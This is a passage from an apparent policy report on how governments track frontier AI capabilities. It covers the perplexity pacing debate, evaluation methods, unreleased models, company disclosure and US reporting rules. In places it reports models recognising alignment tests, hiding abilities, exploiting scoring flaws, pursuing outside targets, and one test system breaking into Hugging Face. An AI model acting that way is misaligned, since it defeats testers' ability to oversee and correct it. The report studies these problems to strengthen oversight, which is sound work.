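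The formula behind the ECI gives a rough estimate of how long the index will remain useful. On a logistic curve, another improvement as large as the one from 2.5% to 41.3% would take the score to about 95%. If progress continued at the same rate, by the end of 2027 the index would be nearly useless for comparing the best models. Progress would also appear to slow as scores neared 100%, even if the underlying ability was rising as fast as before.

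### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity avoids some of these problems because measuring it doesn't require a set of questions, clever prompting or tools. During pre-training, a model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity puts this loss on a different scale, where a model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would score 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 4. Lower scores are better.

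OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants companies to use log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. To start this off, he published results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI would normally keep from its competitors. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

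The results suggest that pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

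Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported a similar plan, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wanted companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit, and suggested using Pachocki's measure.

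Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push developers towards more of that training, which has safety problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

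The first objection has strong evidence behind it. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 is an even clearer example. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by the Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, it had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137), so an authority that ranked the two by loss would get the order wrong.

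Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the gap using models anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If this also applied to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

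Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into pieces in different ways and train on different data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that both affect the score. Even OpenAI's own series may not fully correct for a change in how it divided text after GPT-4, and the company admits its held-out data set is small. A neutral body could reduce these problems by choosing a common text and calculating the loss per character. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble such a data set fairly easily.

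Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable in every other respect. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones are possible, and it may not be obvious whether an unusual training objective is a trick. Larsen and colleagues still support limits on perplexity as part of a wider scheme.

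Much of this criticism is about using perplexity to set limits rather than to measure models. A company has less reason to distort a figure that no rule depends on. Perplexity would be most useful to an observatory as an early signal within one developer's line of models. If Alder's loss fell much faster during training than its predecessor's had, officials would have a good reason to test it soon, even though they couldn't tell from the loss what the finished model would be able to do.

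### Weak elicitation and evaluation awareness

The other measures depend heavily on how well the tester brings out a model's abilities. METR first tries each model on a small practice set, where it chooses suitable supporting software and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Staff check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with, because otherwise they could underrate it. They also review runs in which the model may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which could lead them to overrate it. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

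These choices can also create a false trend. ARC Prize's two setups, for instance, gave Astra very different scores. If an official tester had used the weaker setup in spring and the better one in autumn, the chart would have shown a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

A more recent problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release frontier model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves, such as whether it respects restrictions, rather than its skill. A model can consider the possibility and still act normally, so the 96% does not measure how often the result was misleading. Still, good behaviour in such a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and testers can no longer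 count on having many runs in which the model suspects nothing to use for comparison.

Capability tests are less vulnerable, though not immune. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer without cheating, it clearly has the skill, whatever it thought about the setting. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have held back. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could train a model further to reveal abilities its developer had hidden, and this might also reveal abilities the model itself is hiding. Without such work, a test score is best treated as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

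### What an official series would need

A public body publishing capability figures for years would need tasks that developers had never seen. METR already keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only computing providers that retain none of the data. The public body would need a large reserve of tasks, because any that leaked might end up in the training data of later models. It could publish retired tasks so that outsiders could check their quality and help catch faulty grading of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

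The observatory would also have to keep the tools, number of attempts, budget and grading the same from test to test. This conflicts with getting the best performance from each model, since the best tools for a model in 2027 will probably be better than those of 2026. The simplest solution would be to publish two results for each model, one under the standard conditions and one from the testers' best effort. The standard result would show the trend, and the other would come closer to showing what the model could do for a skilled user.

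New tests should be introduced while the old ones are still useful, so that the same models can be run on both. Suppose the office's old tasks give Alder a horizon of 12 hours, and a harder set introduced the next year gives Alder's successor 18 hours. If the office also ran Alder on the harder set and found a horizon of nine hours, it would know that the successor's horizon was twice as long on the same tasks, rather than the one and a half times it would get by comparing results from different sets. This requires continued access to old models, which is not guaranteed. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer available.

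Finally, the office would need to state a margin of error for every figure, covering uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the model's varying performance. When a model exceeded the range of the tests, the office should report only a lower limit, such as "more than 16 hours". It would also have to recalculate its old figures whenever it found a mistake. If METR had applied its March correction only to new models, a cut of up to 20% in their horizons could have looked like a slowdown in AI progress.

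## What do the present efforts fail to see?

Even a well-kept series of measurements misses the many models and results that don't reach the testers. Developers have models that no outsider can test, and they choose what to publish about the others. They also test in different ways, so readers often can't compare their published results. Some of the most useful evidence, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems now do, exists only inside the company.

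### Unreleased models

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them.

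That percentage is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI chose the problems, and unsolved problems vary widely in difficulty. Outsiders could check the proofs, but they couldn't give the model problems of their own or find out whether it was equally good at other tasks, such as breaking into computers. METR and Epoch AI couldn't place the model on their scales.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the growing gap between what AI can do and our ability to check it "verification asymmetry". Taylor set up the US government's AI testing body and now runs a company that works on trustworthy AI, and therefore has a stake in the argument. Mathematics is the easy case because anyone can verify a machine-checkable proof in minutes. The means of checking lag behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence. But the October release shows that even in mathematics,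 checking a model's answers does not replace testing the model.

OpenAI had already done something similar twice that year. In February, it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), for which it ran an internal model on ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. In the summer, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices OpenAI charged for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In each case, the public learned what the model could do when OpenAI decided to publish.

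The cryptography case was more serious, and outsiders could check much less. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

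US officials seem to have known for months that AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. The companies reportedly told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, about this progress. The article also reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, but the NSA has disputed reports that it made such a request, as Barrett (2026) noted on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

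The public heard about the discovery on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to change their encryption faster. The agency cited disclosures by more than one AI company but gave no details. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was not clear whether the NSA meant this result or something else. On 5 December, the companies confirmed that it was something else. Some outsiders already knew more. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was urgent, in a statement collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). British officials also confirmed that the discovery existed.

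Everyone else had to guess, and the speculation included fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The attack Anthropic had published also caused alarm, but outside cryptographers could read the work and said it wasn't practical.

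Keeping the second discovery secret made sense, since the details could help attackers. The US government also found out before any of these models went on sale, which is what an observatory would be for. But outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement worked. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but without the dates of discovery nobody can check whether that means days or months. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. If so, one American agency already sees much that almost nobody else can, and outside scientists can't judge whether it is checking for the right things.

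### Selective disclosure

A company that releases a model doesn't have to publish everything it knows about the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, measures how much 13 developers disclose. Each company gets a point for every indicator it satisfies, out of 100. The indicators cover how the company builds its main model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release.

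The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used for training, and the use and effects of their models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The ranking is more worrying than the fall for anyone trying to track the frontier, because IBM's models are not among the most capable and the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

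The *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned about extreme risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices as well as their openness. For the winter 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got a D or D−. Experts with other priorities might have graded differently, but the gap between the top three and the rest is large, and it means that outsiders know least about some companies whose models are widely used.

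Promises to a government haven't solved the problem. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight voluntary commitments that the White House drew up in 2023, including one to report publicly what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), scored the companies' public conduct against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of a model) was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

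A company that scored zero may have excellent but undisclosed security, because Wang and colleagues could score only what was public. An official relying on public documents has the same problem with capabilities. If a system card contains no result for some dangerous ability, the developer may have tested for it and found nothing, not tested for it, or found something that it chose not to publish.

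### Results that cannot be compared

In September 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Both cards are detailed and cover leading models released in the same month, so they should be among the easiest to compare.

An official could not tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards which company's model is closer to doing AI research by itself. OpenAI rates Astra on its own scale, while Anthropic includes METR's outside judgement. Both assessments may be sound, but there is no way to convert one into the other.

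Cybersecurity looks more promising, because it is clear whether a model has broken into a computer. But OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, so nobody outside the company can give Mythos 5.1 the same task.

Small choices about how to run a test can matter as much as big ones. Astra's virology score depended on how OpenAI treated refusals, so a reader would have to know how Anthropic treated them before comparing the two companies' results. Instructions can make an even bigger difference. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Astra went after outside targets about 30 times as often when the instructions were vague. If two companies ran that exercise with differently worded instructions, the wording alone could produce an equally large difference between their models' results.

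A company looking for dangers in its own model should use the tools and targets most likely to expose them, and these will differ from one model to another. Because the tests differ, a government can't use the results to determine which company is ahead, or by how much. Developers also have an incentive to choose tests that make them look good, but the differences between their tests don't show that they are doing so.

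### Indicators held inside companies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that the best early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI systems are speeding up AI research. Frontier developers can track this much better than anyone else because they can see which experiments their models design, how much of the code the models write, and how often a researcher has to step in. Outsiders have to infer it from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable.

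The review synthesizes existing evidence, and language models wrote most of the first draft under the researchers' direction, but its account of the incentives is convincing. A company that reports how much of its research is automated shows competitors how fast it is moving, and may attract regulators or bad publicity. So each company has a reason to keep quiet unless the others report too. Sarma and colleagues propose shared measurement standards, perhaps backed by voluntary commitments or by information-sharing agreements arranged with a government's help. These might work if every developer joined, but the company with the most automated research would have the most to lose.

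The review also recommends that officials decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. That is a sensible trigger, but at present officials would have to rely on the companies to tell them it had been reached.

Companies release some of this information. OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November, and Anthropic gave METR a lot of internal information for its assessment that month. In both cases the company decided what to share and when. Neither disclosure gives officials a regular series of figures for every developer.

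### Do public benchmarks and fast releases tell governments enough?

There is a reasonable case that governments don't need much more information than they have. Developers compete for customers, so they usually want to sell a strong model quickly. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the ten mathematical results from the internal version of Astra appeared in the summer and that the model was out by early September, so outsiders waited only weeks to test it. Companies also advertise their successes, and independent groups benchmark new models soon after launch. A finance ministry that wants to know roughly how fast AI is improving at software or mathematics can get a good answer from public sources.

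The public record is likely to be fuller on useful abilities than on dangerous ones, because companies have commercial reasons to publicise a new theorem but good reasons to keep quiet about a new way to attack encryption. Releasing a model may not close this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so people who test the commercial versions will see refusals and may learn little about the underlying ability. Some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, never go on general sale.

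Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. Taylor compares today's testing to a chip factory that checks its wafers only at the end of the production line. That check shows that a wafer has failed but not at which step, and it comes too late to fix the wafer.

### What a compulsory body could and could not fix

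A compulsory body could see most of what voluntary efforts miss about unreleased models, as long as its powers applied whether or not a release was planned. It could require every frontier developer to report which models it has, when it first saw a major new ability and what it found. If this duty had existed in the summer of 2026, officials could have compared when each company discovered the cryptographic weaknesses with when it reported them, and the details could have stayed secret.

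Selective disclosure would also be easier to deal with, because every company would have to answer the same questions, including whether it had looked for a particular ability. A common set of tests would make results much easier to compare. A legal duty to report research automation would remove companies' fear of being the only one to do so, but someone would still have to define how to measure it. If a model writes 90% of a company's code and people make all the important decisions, it isn't obvious what share of the research the model has automated.

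Taylor says that the American testing effort that began in 2023 needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the developers, but had neither the money nor the access to provide them. A law could grant the access without providing enough staff to use it.

Developers can't report what they don't know, even if reporting is compulsory. The cryptographic weaknesses had always existed, but the companies didn't know their models could find them until they tested for it. OpenAI discovered how good its model was at mathematics by giving it thousands of problems. An office that had asked for scores on a fixed list of tests might have missed both abilities. Developers can also be slow to notice what their models have already done. During a test in the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI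 connected it to its own testing.

A legal duty would also not stop models from recognising tests and changing their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure works less well as systems become more capable. One example is a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It is a simple statistical model that outsiders can't inspect because its details are a trade secret, so forcing the company to publish them would solve much of the problem. But Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training records would not be enough for a frontier model that adjusts its behaviour when it detects an evaluation.

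Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The most capable systems in the sample are also under some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the trouble. The argument is stronger for conduct than for capability, because a model can't fake the discovery of a real flaw in an encryption method, though it could hide its ability to find one.

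## Why is tracking still voluntary and divided?

Most frontier developers are American, and for about 15 months a US executive order required them to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, federal officials have relied on agreements with the companies, and sometimes on pressure they would find very hard to resist.

### Promises and a short-lived duty to report

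In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. They agreed to test their systems for safety and security before release, let outside experts take part in testing, and share information about risks with governments and each other. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes today's federal policy as a continuation of the commitment to test before release. But the commitments did not specify the tests or name an office to receive the results, so a company could keep its promises and still tell officials very little.

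At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers from the United States and several other countries made similar promises. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. These promises were more specific, but each company still chose its own thresholds and tests.

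Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some reporting compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training run, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. As far as outsiders could tell, no general-purpose model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order would mostly apply to the next generation of models.

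In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put these reports on a regular timetable. Every quarter, a company would say whether it had done a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Alder's developer would have had to disclose the January training run before it began. Officials could then have asked for the April test results by the summer, even if the company never meant to sell the model. The rule would have created something fairly close to an observatory. Its main weakness was that it relied on the companies' own tests, which officials might have struggled to compare.

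Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule. A later order, reproduced by CounselStack, required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

### The federal tester

CAISI began in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has never had the power to require companies to hand over their models, so it depends on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out other frontier companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed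 in May 2026 to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

CAISI has had little money for this work. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, much less than it costs to train one frontier model. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wondered whether CAISI could review every model companies might submit, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. A commentary published by AEI, a conservative think tank, suggested that the government as a whole may lack the in-house expertise to evaluate frontier models quickly enough.

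CAISI also lost much of its public role in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but outsiders could not use its findings to check a developer's system card during the pause.

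### The order of June 2026

Trump had planned to sign the new order in May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry concern that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. PBS reported that Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It cut the time the government had to examine a model from 90 days to 30.

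The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the NSA the main technical role. Agencies must develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government can help choose. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

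This system has gaps as a way to track capabilities. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but mediocre at hacking. It is also tied to release, so officials might not have seen Alder until June, and might never have seen it if the company had kept it for its own use. The Congressional Research Service added that major developers could decline to take part, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find every risk.

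Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its terms, based on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, although officials had not clearly defined either condition. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Officials also asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, not early snapshots, which makes the framework less useful for spotting a new ability early.

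Under one stricter reported term, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access during the review. That would affect internal deployment, which most proposals have neglected, but only until the review ended and only for models the company chose to submit. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

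### Can a company refuse?

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, GovConWire reported, so it shut off both models for everyone.

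According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed it concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. Still, it had tested the safeguards with the US government and others in the weeks before launch, and this cooperation did not prevent the shutdown.

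The government lifted the controls around the start of July. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed this to Anthropic's promises, including one to detect and deal with security risks proactively. According to GovConWire, the company also committed to expanding the government's access before release. Anthropic may well have been willing to offer this anyway, but it did so after losing its two best products for more than two weeks.

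Later in June, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to start with about 20 partners or to need approval for each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

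DW, citing Axios, reported in July that the White House had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wider launch. But Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House had said it neither approved nor disapproved the release decision. If so, OpenAI waited even though it was free to ignore the officials who were deciding which customers it could serve.

The government wasn't consistent either. Ten days after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described as a rival to Mythos in cyber capability. The release drew much less political pushback. The difference may be justified, because OpenAI was working on its model with security companies and researchers, while Fable 5 was on general sale. But without published criteria, nobody outside the discussions can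 tell whether it was.

The arrangement has critics on both the right and the left. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that the order may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, referring to the US agency that approves new medicines. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it a de facto licensing system and urged Congress to act.

"Voluntary" therefore means that no federal law requires a company to submit its models for review and that the order sets no penalty for refusing. But Levi and colleagues warn that a company that refuses could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Officials can also use powers meant for other purposes, as they did with export controls, so taking part is probably the only sensible choice for most frontier developers.

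But this pressure is a poor substitute for a legal duty to report. It gives officials a lot of influence over a few releases but no regular, comparable figures on every developer's models. It could also make companies less open, because a company that reports a worrying ability may quickly have its model pulled from the market. Companies would have less to fear from an office that only collected information.

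### The September accord

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have independent board members oversee the whole process.

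An observatory would need monitoring during training, which the June order did much less to encourage. But under the accord, the results go to the company's board, not to a government office. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Its text does allow for the measures to become law later. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

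On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as chair. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies report breaches, hacks and similar problems, which would track incidents rather than capabilities.

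Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

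### Which explanations fit the record?

There are at least six plausible explanations for why tracking is still voluntary and divided, and the timing of the 2025 revocation helps to separate them. American developers had a federal duty to report on 19 January 2025 but not two days later, after a new president who opposed the policy had taken office. In that time, their trade secrets had not become more valuable, the tests had not got worse and the Commerce Department had not lost its experts.

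That policy was fragile because Congress had never put it into law, so any president could revoke it. Many Republicans and companies had considered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act an overreach, and the quarterly rule might not have survived a legal challenge. The best explanation for the lack of compulsory federal tracking is therefore political, since Congress passed no law and Trump didn't want Biden's order.

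Fear of losing ground to China was an important part of the politics. Trump gave it as a reason for cancelling the May signing, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", so China may not have been the whole reason. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks used the China argument in June against delaying releases. But that month the administration held back two American companies' leading models, even though this could also help Chinese competitors. The fear of China seems to have done more to prevent permanent rules than sudden interventions.

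Developers probably disclose little voluntarily because doing so can put them at a disadvantage. A company that submits a model for review may launch it later than a competitor that doesn't, while everyone benefits if officials find a danger. This is a standard reason for making a rule compulsory, and some large developers accept it. OpenAI has asked Congress for common testing, and Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. But the industry is divided. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers worry about rules that favour the largest companies, and Sacks was reportedly speaking for people in the industry when he objected to even a voluntary order.

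Trade secrets only partly explain why tracking is still voluntary and divided. Officials may ask about a model's architecture and training data, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of such information would attract attackers. These are serious reasons to keep reports confidential and secure. But five large developers have agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, so secrecy can't be an absolute barrier to sharing them with the government. Secrecy explains much better why the public and competing companies see so little.

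The US government's lack of expertise limits how much testing it can do, and would limit a compulsory body too. But it doesn't explain why reporting is voluntary, because receiving a company's own results takes far fewer people than testing the model. Companies also take part voluntarily in Britain, where UK AISI has a more established role than its American counterpart. US policy may also have caused some of the lack of expertise. The June order gave agencies new work without new money, and a government that doesn't require reports has little reason to hire people to read them.

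Disagreement over how best to test a model's abilities is also a weak explanation for the lack of a legal duty. Biden's order used training computation to decide who had to report, which didn't require agreement on a test, and California's later law does the same. The disagreement does, however, help explain why the results that developers and testers publish are so hard to combine.

The work is divided within the federal government for a simpler reason. Each agency became involved because of its existing job. The Commerce Department had the technical standards experts and the power to control exports, the NSA had the expertise in codes and hacking, and the Treasury was worried about attacks on banks. No law specified who was in charge. The June order then gave the Treasury, the NSA and the domestic cybersecurity agency joint responsibility for designing the tests and the framework, and gave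 the Commerce Department only a consulting role. Some officials reportedly complained that this duplicated CAISI's work.

By December, CAISI had testing agreements, the NSA had classified benchmarks, and a task force under the director of national intelligence was overseeing the companies' promises. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to bring frontier AI oversight into a civilian-led federal framework, argues that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Frazier and Rozenshtein also think that a stable policy will have to come from Congress, because the president can change the current one at any time.

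## What do the laws in force require developers to report?

The United States has no federal duty to report, but California and the European Union have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws rely mainly on policies and tests that the developers design themselves.

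### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained a frontier model or started training one. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside testers, protects model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise on each topic. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

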